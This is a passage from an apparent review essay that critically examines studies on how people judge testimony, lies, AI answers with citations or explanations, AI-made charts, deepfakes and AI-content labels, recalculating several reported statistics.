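Audio did as much harm as video, so the sight of the witness can't be the whole explanation. The paper explains the results with a model in which people give each of several cues a weight and add them up. In such a model, a voice could add further cues, such as how sure the witness sounds, and so reduce the witnessing conditions' share of the total. Readers may also have done better because they could reread the sentence about the street lighting.

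A recording of testimony is good evidence of what the witness said in court, just as the video of Sanders was good evidence of what he said. But it is no better than a transcript as evidence of what happened in the street. People in this experiment treated it as better evidence of that when the witness had been in a poor position to see.

### Lies in writing, in sound and on video

In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) predicted that video would make lies harder to detect by distracting people from what the speaker says. People commonly expect the opposite, that they will see a witness's lie in the face or posture. The researchers recorded 14 people who each described one real bad experience and one invented one, in accounts averaging about a minute and a half. Then 246 participants each judged eight accounts, four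 true and four false, from video, audio or a transcript.

The percentages in the table come from the accuracy scores that Bogaard and colleagues report. Discrimination is again the first figure minus the second.

| | True accounts believed | False accounts believed | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 60.7% | 60.7% | 0.0 |
| Transcript | 58.8% | 60.5% | −1.7 |
| Video | 58.2% | 63.4% | −5.1 |

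Video came last, as Bogaard and colleagues had predicted, but the differences between formats could easily be due to chance. More importantly, people couldn't tell truth from lies in any format. They believed about 60% of what they heard, saw or read, whether or not it was true. Bogaard and colleagues correctly report that participants judged truths more accurately than lies, but this is because participants called most statements true, and so were right about most of the true ones.

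Earlier findings on format are mixed. Bogaard and colleagues cite some experiments in which people did worst with video and others in which format made no difference. Across many studies, people judge correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a format can add or remove little accuracy.

The better clues to lying are in the words. Liars tend to give fewer details, for example, and contradict themselves more. But participants held correct beliefs about only 5.5 of 17 such verbal clues on average, and reading a transcript instead of watching the speaker is not much use to someone who doesn't know what to look for in the words. The experiment may also have understated the effect of format, because everyone read the list of verbal clues before judging the accounts. That could have made viewers of the video pay more attention to the words than they usually would.

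Prior knowledge may explain why format mattered for the eyewitness and not for the liars. People know that a witness who had a poor view is less reliable, and the recordings seem to have made them use that knowledge less. When judging the liars, they had little useful knowledge that a recording could lead them to neglect.

### Calling a true report fake

A politician who denies a true report is asking people to believe him over the report. Chesney and Citron's term "liar's dividend" implies that this should work better as people come to think that reports and recordings are easy to fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants received a report of a politician's real scandal, and some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the report fake. One kind of response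 stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents in the hope of rallying supporters.

Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician across party lines when the report was in writing, and they raised it more than an apology or silence did. They were largely ineffective against a video of the scandal.

People who consider how an account was produced would respond this way, as long as videos are harder to fake than written reports. But a clip also conveys tone and expression that a summary leaves out, and these could make a scandal feel worse whether or not they make people more certain that it happened.

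The experiments don't measure how well people tell false denials from true ones, because every scandal was real. Participants who dismissed a false denial of a real video might have dismissed a true denial of a fake one just as readily.

Schiff and colleagues collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when making a convincing video with AI still took more skill than most people had. Videos have since become easier to fake, which makes them weaker evidence. People who know this should give a politician's denial more weight than the study's participants did, which would help honest politicians as well as liars. A new experiment would have to show people both real and faked videos, and have politicians deny both, to test whether people can tell honest denials from false ones.

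## Whether citations, passages and explanations help people spot wrong AI answers

Many studies of AI systems show people both right and wrong answers to test whether they can tell them apart. Some also vary what accompanies the answer. For example, an AI system that says traffic on Mill Lane has fallen might link to the council's counts, quote a paragraph from the council's report, explain its reasoning or state how confident it is.

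Citations, passages and explanations could each help or mislead a reader. A reader who opens a cited link and checks the source should accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. But a reader who takes the link itself as a sign that the answer is sound will accept more answers of both kinds. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if they report results for right and wrong answers separately, and not all of them do.

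### Links that raise trust whether or not they work

The largest experiment on this question is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), with 4,927 American adults. In January 2024, Li and Aral ran nine Google searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults, and saved the answers written by the feature now called AI Overviews. Each participant rated all nine answers from 1 to 7 for how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy they seemed. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of these five ratings. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend.

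Everyone read answers with the same wording. One group saw them as plain AI answers. Another saw them laid out as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written them. The other four groups each saw AI answers with one addition. The table shows how each group's average ratings differed from those for plain AI answers.

| | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
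| AI answer with reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with a description of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These are small differences on a seven-point scale. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but their evidence for this is weak. Their main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also ran a better test, which repeatedly reassigned participants to groups at random. In 27% of these reassignments, chance alone produced a difference in trust as large as the one they observed. The evidence is stronger for the difference in willingness to share, where the figure was 2.4%, and for the effect of links on trust, where it was 3%.

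Li and Aral then tested whether faulty links affected trust. For seven of the nine answers, they made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the links group saw three of these faulty versions. A faulty link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that links raise trust whether or not they are valid.

That conclusion is fair, but the experiment gave people little reason to react, because they could usually discover the fault only by clicking and the answer's text stayed the same. The result shows that people rarely notice or penalize a bad link. It doesn't show that links make them believe wrong answers, since overlooking a broken link is not the same as accepting a false claim.

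Two of Google's answers contained real errors, so they provide a little evidence on that second point. The answer about fighting inflation recommended some measures for fighting deflation, and cited an article about deflation. The answer about vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster. Links clearly raised trust in the inflation answer but not in the vaccine answer. They also raised trust in two of the other seven. Nine answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't suggest that links raised trust only in answers that deserved it.

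The helpfulness figures are a clearer example of irrelevant information affecting trust. Li and Aral chose these percentages at random, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others. Participants trusted answers with high percentages 0.21 points more than answers with low ones. The effects of high and low percentages largely cancelled out in the group's average, so the table shows almost no change.

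All of these results are ratings, and participants did not have to accept an answer or act on it. They also concern an early version of Google's AI search.

### The full source, three passages or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether people accepted AI answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. They had GPT-OSS:20B, a language model from OpenAI, read three popular articles about protecting threatened animals and extract five facts from each, such as where the study took place and what it found. The model made no mistakes, so they also instructed it to write plausible wrong answers. For example, an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, reported that giving predators other food cut nest losses from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that breeding success rose by 35%.

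Each of 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by the model.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
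| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Discrimination | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

The last three rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Take 100 answers with AI explanations, and let *a* be the number of right answers that people accept. They accept 86.5 answers in all, so 86.5 − *a* of these are wrong, and they reject the other 30 − (86.5 − *a*) wrong answers. Correct judgments are the right answers accepted plus the wrong answers rejected:

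*a* + 30 − (86.5 − *a*) = 80.8

This gives *a* = 68.65, or 98% of the 70 right answers. The remaining 17.85 acceptances are 60% of the 30 wrong ones.

The share of correct judgments was similar for all three kinds of support, and the differences could be due to chance. But this measure hid how many wrong answers people missed with the AI explanation, because the explanation helped them accept right answers, which were more common. Participants' confidence in their own judgments was almost identical in all three groups, so they did not notice the problem either.

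Signal detection analysis suggests that people with the explanation were much readier to accept any answer, but perhaps only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation, while the criterion (c) was about −0.35, −0.07 and −1.16 respectively. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and because d′ changes quickly when acceptance is close to 100%.

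The participants' readiness to accept was partly reasonable, because Irons and colleagues had told them that "a different AI" would check each answer and say whether it was correct. But the model that gave the answers also wrote the explanations, and it had been told to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway, but participants who expected an independent check mostly got arguments for the answer. A justification that would appear whether the answer was right or wrong has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that was free to disagree, or that had to argue both sides, might have helped people more.

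The explanation also increased people's trust in the system that wrote the answers, although the answers were no better. People who read explanations rated their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the article and 4.3 for those with the passages. Ratings of the supporting material itself hardly differed.

Passages look like a good compromise. People spent over a quarter less time with them than with the full article and accepted fewer wrong answers, though they also rejected more right ones. Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a list or summary, so a careful reader may reject an answer because they can't confirm part of it. For these longer answers, people judged more accurately with the full article than with the AI explanation. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy did not clearly differ between the kinds of support.

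The best choice also depends on how often the AI system is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, they would judge more answers correctly with the AI explanation than with the full article once the system was right more than about 82% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would judge about 95% of answers correctly with the explanation and 90% with the article. But someone who accepted every answer unread would also be correct 95% of the time, and people with the explanation would still accept 60% of the errors. A poor method of checking can therefore look better as models improve. These estimates assume that acceptance rates stay fixed, but the rates might change as people learn how accurate the system is.

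### Explanations with the evidence beside them

Participants who read an explanation in that experiment could not open the article. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) let all 208 participants see the evidence and varied only the explanation. They considered eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged each claim true or false and got half of them right. Participants could open two relevant documents on the same screen, and then chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research.

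| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Discrimination | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |

The explanations did not reliably change how often people used either kind of verdict, so they neither produced the over-reliance that Irons and colleagues found nor helped people find errors.

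The explanations may have done no harm because the documents were available. Another possible reason is that these explanations quoted the parts of the documents that had influenced the model, which made bad arguments easier to catch. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. The tasks also differed. People can choose "Do more research" out of caution, without having found anything wrong.

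People read less when they had an explanation. About 83% of those without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Reading less might matter more with longer documents, where few readers would notice selective quotes in an explanation.

People who trusted the AI system less said they used the evidence more often. The correlation was −0.29, so trust accounts for about 8% of the variation in evidence use. People who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking. But participants rated their trust at the end, after seeing several wrong verdicts, so checking could also have led to distrust. The correlation also doesn't show that people who checked more were better at finding errors.

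The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and participants tried to judge the documents' reliability from their format, language and, most often, use of statistics. Statistics can be a good reason to believe something, but their presence alone does not make a document more reliable, because false documents can contain just as many.

### Written and visual explanations

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared written and visual explanations in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered 20 questions. For each question, they decided alone, then saw the AI system's suggestion, then saw that suggestion again with one of six kinds of support. The written explanation described the system's reasoning, and the visual one marked and labelled the parts of an image that the system had relied on.

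The paper is inconsistent about which version improved decisions. According to the abstract, written explanations made people more accurate. According to the results section, visual explanations did, but the same section also lists them among the kinds of support that had no significant effect. Two labels have probably been swapped, but it isn't clear which. The trust ratings don't show which version is right, because they fell by about 0.3 points in both groups, and with only 18 people in each, that change could easily be due to chance.

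The results from before participants saw any explanation are more useful. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, participants who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42%). They were about as likely to give up a right answer after bad advice as to correct a wrong one after good advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people were at least somewhat more willing to adopt good advice than bad.

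### Length and stated confidence

Readers who can't check an explanation may judge it by its length. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. All three models are now old, but newer models can also give long explanations for wrong answers.

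In the same experiments, people usually overestimated how accurate the models were. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect each model's own level of confidence, people overestimated less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The new wording gave people information about the answer, which extra length did not.

Stated confidence can help only if it reliably indicates accuracy. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They first answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The system was scripted to be right on 10 of the puzzles.

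The researchers called a label well calibrated when it gave right advice high confidence or wrong advice low confidence, as it did on eight puzzles. They reversed the labels on seven others, giving wrong advice high confidence or right advice low confidence. The remaining five had medium confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by only 2 points on those with reversed labels.

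When the confidence labels were misleading, people both accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. They gave up right answers more readily when wrong advice came with high confidence than with low confidence. People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it when right advice came with low confidence, but usually switched when it came with high confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when the confidence labels were wrong, because they rated the advice as slightly less useful on those puzzles (2.09 compared with 2.21 on a four-point scale). The label itself affected ratings more, with advice labelled high-confidence averaging 2.48 and advice labelled low-confidence averaging 1.87. The accuracy results show that people largely followed the labels, whether or not this helped them.

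The experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether having labels is better than having none. Each kind of label also appeared with different puzzles, always in the same order, so the puzzles may account for some of the 18-point difference.

How much a confidence label helps people depends on its accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of answers labeled high confidence and 50% of those labeled low confidence. If 60 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones are labeled high confidence, people accept 84% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 26 points. If the system instead labels half of each kind as high confidence, people who respond to the labels in the same way accept 70% of both, and their discrimination is zero.

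Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment came close to the second case. The researchers chose claims so that the model was as likely to be wrong when it reported high certainty as when it reported low certainty. But participants used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of its low-certainty ones. Because they could also read the evidence, they still used many more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

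### Two findings about coloured highlighting

An AI system can also mark its confidence within an answer by colouring parts according to how likely they are to be right. Two experiments on this seem to conflict. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that highlighting doubtful information in colour helped people spot errors and make better decisions when comparing products with an AI search tool. Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust whether the system's confidence was high or low.

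The two studies conflict in large part because they measured different outcomes. Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to make choices that could be right or wrong. Li and Aral asked people to rate whole answers, and a lower rating is not necessarily a worse judgment. Suppose an AI answer says that traffic on Mill Lane fell from 2,400 vehicles a day to 1,500, and highlights the second number as doubtful. A reader might trust the answer less, look up the council's counts and find the correct figure. Li and Aral would count this as a loss of trust, while Spatharioti and colleagues would count it as a success.

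Li and Aral's figures also don't support their claim about high confidence. Some of their answers had green highlighting on statements that Google had found support for and orange on doubtful ones, while others had only orange. No answer had only green, so the experiment never tested high-confidence highlighting by itself. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the fall came from the orange-only answers, which lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the answers with both colours left it almost unchanged.

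Li and Aral used orange highlighting on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, and told participants that it meant Google had found different information or nothing relevant. The highlighting therefore gave people a good reason for doubt, and a reader who ignored it would have been overconfident. It clearly lowered trust in both of the answers with known errors, and also in three of the other seven.

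The two experiments are therefore compatible, but Li and Aral's results can't confirm that highlighting helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer, which could mean that they discounted doubtful claims without thinking much about them. They also couldn't check those claims within the task, because Li and Aral had removed the links from the highlighted answers.

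### How often people check

Evidence can help people find errors only if they look at it. In Li and Aral's experiment, links led people to spend about six seconds longer on each answer and make about one extra click for every three answers. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time, and one about health in which they did so around 7% of the time.

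People looked at the evidence much more often when it was on the same screen. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. But participants were paid to assess a fact-checking system, and the whole task directed their attention to the evidence. Irons and colleagues excluded participants' work on articles where they had not opened enough of the supporting material, so their results come from people who did look at it.

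A good source could lose most of its benefit if few readers check it. In another invented example, a quarter of readers open the source and do as well as Irons and colleagues' participants did with the full article. The other three quarters take the link as a good sign and accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Overall, readers accept about 90% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones, so their discrimination is about 24 points, compared with 65 for those who opened the source.

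In ordinary conversations, chatbots may not give people a source to open. The answers Biswas and Lin examined often referred to an outside authority but rarely included a written-out web address, so many people who wanted to check a source may have had to find it themselves.

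## How people judge charts, photographs and video made by AI

When an AI system writes an answer and draws a chart to go with it, a mistake in its calculations can appear in both. The chart seems to give the reader a way to check the answer, but to catch the mistake she would have to know what an accurate chart of those figures looks like, or go back to the figures.

### Charts that novices make with ChatGPT

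Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, asked 20 people with no training in data analysis or design to make charts with ChatGPT. Half worked with data on films and half with data on cars. Each completed three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres usually perform better. Three researchers experienced in chart design reviewed all 60 conversations and agreed on what was wrong with each of the 178 charts.

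They judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 barely usable. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each. The most common were missing units (70 cases), labels that did not suit the data, such as sums of money in scientific notation (68), and shortened axes (50). Some of these flaws do little harm. For example, an axis that starts above zero exaggerates differences in a bar chart but is often sensible in a scatterplot.

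Participants rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, and some called a chart clear as long as they could read its labels. One described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although this person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws. These responses fit the idea that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, but Lee and colleagues did not vary how clear the charts were, so they can't show that clarity caused the trust. Seven participants attributed their trust to ChatGPT doing what they asked.

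Two participants received line charts of film budgets and earnings that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures in one case and added them up in the other. Both calculations can be correct. If studios release ten films costing $40 million each in one year and 40 films costing $20 million each in a later year, the average budget halves while the total doubles from $400 million to $800 million. A reader who sees only one chart can't tell from its clarity that the other calculation would reverse the trend.

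Lee and colleagues found that participants tried to verify data only three times in the 60 sessions. ChatGPT presented none of the 42 unusable or barely usable charts as faulty, although it often suggested an optional improvement. When participants tried to remove clutter, they failed in 11 of 16 attempts.

Despite these flaws, participants drew few false conclusions. They wrote down three to five conclusions after each task, and only 11 were factually wrong, about 4% to 6% of the total. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems. The study had no handmade charts for comparison, and the same people might have done worse with a spreadsheet. The average of 1.89 flaws is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues report 1.33 and 1.59 flaws per chart for the two types of session, which can't average 1.89 unless they counted differently.

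Gemini and Claude made fewer design errors than ChatGPT. When Lee and colleagues gave them the opening request from each session, their charts averaged 0.72 and 1.05 flaws, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first charts. But Claude sometimes left out data without mentioning it, and once described "the strong downward slope you see" beside an empty chart. No participants saw these answers, so we don't know whether they would have believed the description or the chart. In experiments by Kong and colleagues, readers tended to remember a title's message even when the chart contradicted it.

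### Dashboards padded with irrelevant detail

A display can also mislead when everything in it is correct. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict whether American law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time. That figure sounds impressive unless the reader knows that predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

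The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. All of them saw the candidate's details, the model's prediction and some basic information about the model, including that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it. A second group also saw figures for the model's accuracy. A third group saw those figures, graphs comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar candidates. The researchers made these dashboards without AI, and chose details that were accurate but didn't help participants judge whether the model was fair.

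People with the fullest dashboard agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They scored 25.3 on the trust scale, compared with 16.8 for people with only the basic information. They also over-relied on the model more often, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. Correll and colleagues do not give matching figures for correct predictions, so we can't tell whether the dashboard made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones or just more willing to accept both.

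Agreeing with the model more often is not necessarily a mistake, since an accuracy of 93.7% is some reason to accept its predictions. But the accuracy figures alone did not clearly raise agreement. Agreement rose only when people also saw the graphs and the profiles of similar candidates, which were a worse reason to agree. The profiles showed how those candidates had actually done in the exam, not what the model predicted for them. This helped hide that the model would have failed every Black man.

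People given the extra detail were also less likely to notice the discrimination. Of the 28 people with only basic information, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. The basic-information group also rated the model less fair across race, at 3.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8 in both other groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not clearly differ, and nobody fully worked out the model's rule.

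This is better evidence that irrelevant detail persuades people than that graphs do, because the fullest dashboard added facts as well as pictures, and no group read the same facts as plain text. Needlessly long written explanations had a similar effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, so irrelevant detail may well persuade people in any format.

### Telling AI-made displays from real ones

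Recent image generators can produce a whole dashboard, receipt or official notice with readable text. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognise such images. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 images in six categories, one of which included charts and dashboards. Some images looked like clean screenshots, and others looked like scans, faxes or photographs of a screen. Twenty university students judged a sample of 100 AI-made images and 100 real ones, with five students judging each image.

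| | AI-made images called AI-made | Real images called AI-made | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual students | 60.2% | 35.8% | 62.2% |
| Majority of the five students | 63.0% | 27.0% | 68.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because there were equal numbers of AI-made and real images. The 63% is the share of AI-made images that the majority of students identified correctly, although Yang and colleagues sometimes describe it as the students' average accuracy. Guessing would give 50% correct, and individual students ranged from 44% to 78%.

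A student's opinion that an image was AI-made was weak evidence that it was. Students were about 1.7 times as likely to call an image AI-made when it was (60.2%) as when it was real (35.8%). If half of all images were AI-made, an image that one student called AI-made would still have about a 37% chance of being real.

The test measured whether students could identify an image's origin, not whether they believed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-made chart can be accurate and a real document can contain false claims. Someone who can't tell that a bank statement is synthetic might still doubt it because of who sent it. Yang and colleagues don't report separate human results for charts, and all the AI-made images came from one generator. They also edited some of the real images to look faxed, cropped or compressed, which could have made them look suspicious and increased false alarms.

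Asking an AI system whether an image is real may not help much either. On average, fifteen AI models caught 31.2% of the AI-made images, and 24.7% of the charts, dashboards and similar displays. When they wrongly called an image real, their explanations often cited its professional layout. Those explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers, but layout is poor evidence that an image is real, because the generator had copied it from real documents. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 76% of the charts and similar displays and GPT-5.4 caught 2%, though newer models have since succeeded both.

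### AI-edited pictures and false memories

An edited photograph can interfere with a viewer's memory of the original. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 pictures, gave them an unrelated task, and then showed them a second set. One group saw the original pictures again. Another saw versions edited by AI, for example to add soldiers to a scene or remove visible effects of climate change. The other two groups saw short AI-made videos, based either on the originals or on the edited versions. The researchers then tested what people remembered of the original pictures.

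Edited pictures increased false memories, and videos made from edited pictures increased them most. People who saw these videos reported 2.05 times as many false memories as people who saw the original pictures twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in their false memories. When the edits changed the people in a picture, 45.3% of the memories these video viewers reported were false.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the harm from editing, because the group that saw the originals twice had an accurate reminder, which should have improved their memory. A group that saw nothing the second time would show how many errors people make from forgetting alone, and the gap between that group and the groups that saw edited versions would probably be smaller.

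The experiment also doesn't show that pictures distort memory more than words do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had watched a car accident gave different estimates of the cars' speed depending on whether the question used a verb such as "smashed" or "contacted". They also cite research in which people came to falsely remember being lost in a shopping mall as children. In a recent replication, 35% of participants reported the false memory. To compare the formats, a researcher would have to give one group an edited picture and another a written description with the same false detail.

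Trusting a later picture over memory can be reasonable, because photographs have usually been more accurate. A person who remembers her own street differently from a photograph would often be wise to trust the photograph. This becomes risky when a phone edits pictures automatically, because she may have no reason to suspect that the picture has changed.

### Political video made by AI

People who can't recognise an AI-made video might still find it less convincing than a real one. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 632 Americans. Participants read about an invented ballot proposal on federal housing assistance and said how they would vote. They then watched a real or AI-made video arguing for or against the proposal, and answered again. They learned only afterwards that the video might be AI-made.

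The change in people's answers did not differ significantly between real and AI-made videos. Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes influenced opinions "just as effectively as real media". Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because a real difference can be too small or too variable to reach significance, and the report doesn't give the size of the difference or a margin of error.

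The other reason is that Amacher and colleagues ignored the direction of each change. If a video in favour of the proposal moved ten people two points towards voting yes, the average change was two points. If it moved five of them two points towards yes and five two points towards no, their measure still gave an average change of two points, even though the group's average answer stayed the same. Some people also change their answers when they are asked the same question twice. The report describes no group that answered twice without watching a video, so some of the movement may have had nothing to do with the videos.

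The result is still plausible, because the matched real and AI-made versions gave people much the same argument in the same format. But Wittenberg and colleagues found that format affected people's opinions less than it affected their belief that an event had happened. Amacher and colleagues tested only opinions, so their study can't show whether AI-made footage of an invented event is as convincing as real footage of a real one.

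Only 16.4% of people who saw an AI-made video said it was a deepfake, and 58.7% thought it was real. Across real and AI-made videos, 19.3% of people answered "deepfake". If about half of the participants saw each kind, then about 22% called the real videos fake, so people suspected real videos at least as often as AI-made ones. People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes were right 40.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who were not at all familiar.

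### Warnings before a deepfake

Amacher and colleagues told people about deepfakes only after measuring their opinions. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) suggests that an earlier warning might not have protected them. Participants watched a deepfake video and answered questions about whether the person in it was guilty. Most relied on what they had seen, even after reading an explicit warning that the video was fake. This was true even of people who said they believed the warning.

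The video may have persuaded people more than its evidence justified, since a viewer who knows that a confession is fake should treat it as no evidence of guilt. But the paper acknowledges that the framing of the task could explain the result instead. People who watch a video and then answer questions about it may assume that the researchers want answers based on the video, just as a reader can say who committed the murder in a novel without believing that it happened.

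General warnings can also make people suspicious of real content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which warnings made people more sceptical of videos whether or not they were deepfakes. Jenkins and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave people feedback on their attempts to spot fakes. Labelling each AI-made item should avoid this problem because each label gives information only about the item it is attached to.

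### Labels on AI-made images

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested such labels in April 2025 with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged the claims in 24 imitation social media posts. Twelve posts had human-made images and twelve had AI-made ones, and half the claims in each group were true. For example, a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the series *Wednesday* had an AI-made image, while a false claim about an unknown species at Chernobyl had an ordinary photograph.

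One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image. The last group saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts, with some AI-made images unlabelled and some human-made ones labelled. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Image and claim | Effect of labels on correct judgments |
|---|---|
| AI-made image, false claim | More correct |
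| AI-made image, true claim | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear change |

Labeling AI-made images slightly increased how often people correctly rejected false claims shown with them, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also led people to doubt more true claims that had AI-made images and believe more false claims that had human-made ones. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d′ falling from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely statistically significant difference. Labels did not change how confident people were in their answers.

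Whether labels help therefore depends on what share of the false posts people see have AI-made images. Suppose, as an invented example, that labels lead people to reject three more of every 100 false claims with AI-made images, but to accept three more of every 100 with human-made images. If 20 of 100 false posts have AI-made images, labels lead the average reader to reject 0.6 more of those 20 and accept 2.4 more of the other 80. In total, that reader believes about two more of the 100 false posts.

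### How a label about origin becomes a verdict on truth

The label means only that AI made the image, but readers may treat it as evidence about the news itself. For example, a reader who sees it on the post about Lady Gaga may not know whether the news is true, and the post gives her little else to go on. If she can't think of a good reason to illustrate real news with an invented picture, she may decide that the news is probably invented too.

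The next post, about the species at Chernobyl, has no label. If she takes the label as a warning about false posts, its absence suggests to her that the platform has checked this one and found nothing wrong. She is now more likely to believe the claim, even though nobody has checked it. Researchers who study fact-checking call this the "implied truth effect". Höltervennhoff and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that the labels draw people's attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as giving a real photograph a false caption.

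A participant in one of their discussion groups made the first of these mistakes while praising labels: "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not." An image can be real, in that a camera took it, while the claim beside it is false.

Her reasoning would be sound if AI-made images mostly accompanied false claims. If 60% of false posts had such images and only 20% of true ones did, the label would have a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 against a claim. In the experiment the ratio was 1 to 1, because the researchers had paired AI-made images equally often with true and false claims. They had to rewrite captions because they couldn't find enough true posts with AI-made images on fact-checking websites. Those websites concentrate on false claims, so the shortage doesn't show how common such posts are elsewhere. Still, participants may have reasonably expected AI-made images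 to accompany false claims more often, even though they didn't in the experiment.

The results also fit a reader who doesn't confuse a picture's origin with the truth of the claim. Without labels, she might mistake an AI-made picture of Lady Gaga in costume for a photograph and count it as evidence that the news is true. The label removes that evidence, so she should become less confident, even though the claim is true. The lack of a label on the Chernobyl picture gives her some reason to think it is a real photograph, which would be better evidence than a fake. She would still be wrong about the claim, but because the caption is false, not because she misunderstood the label.

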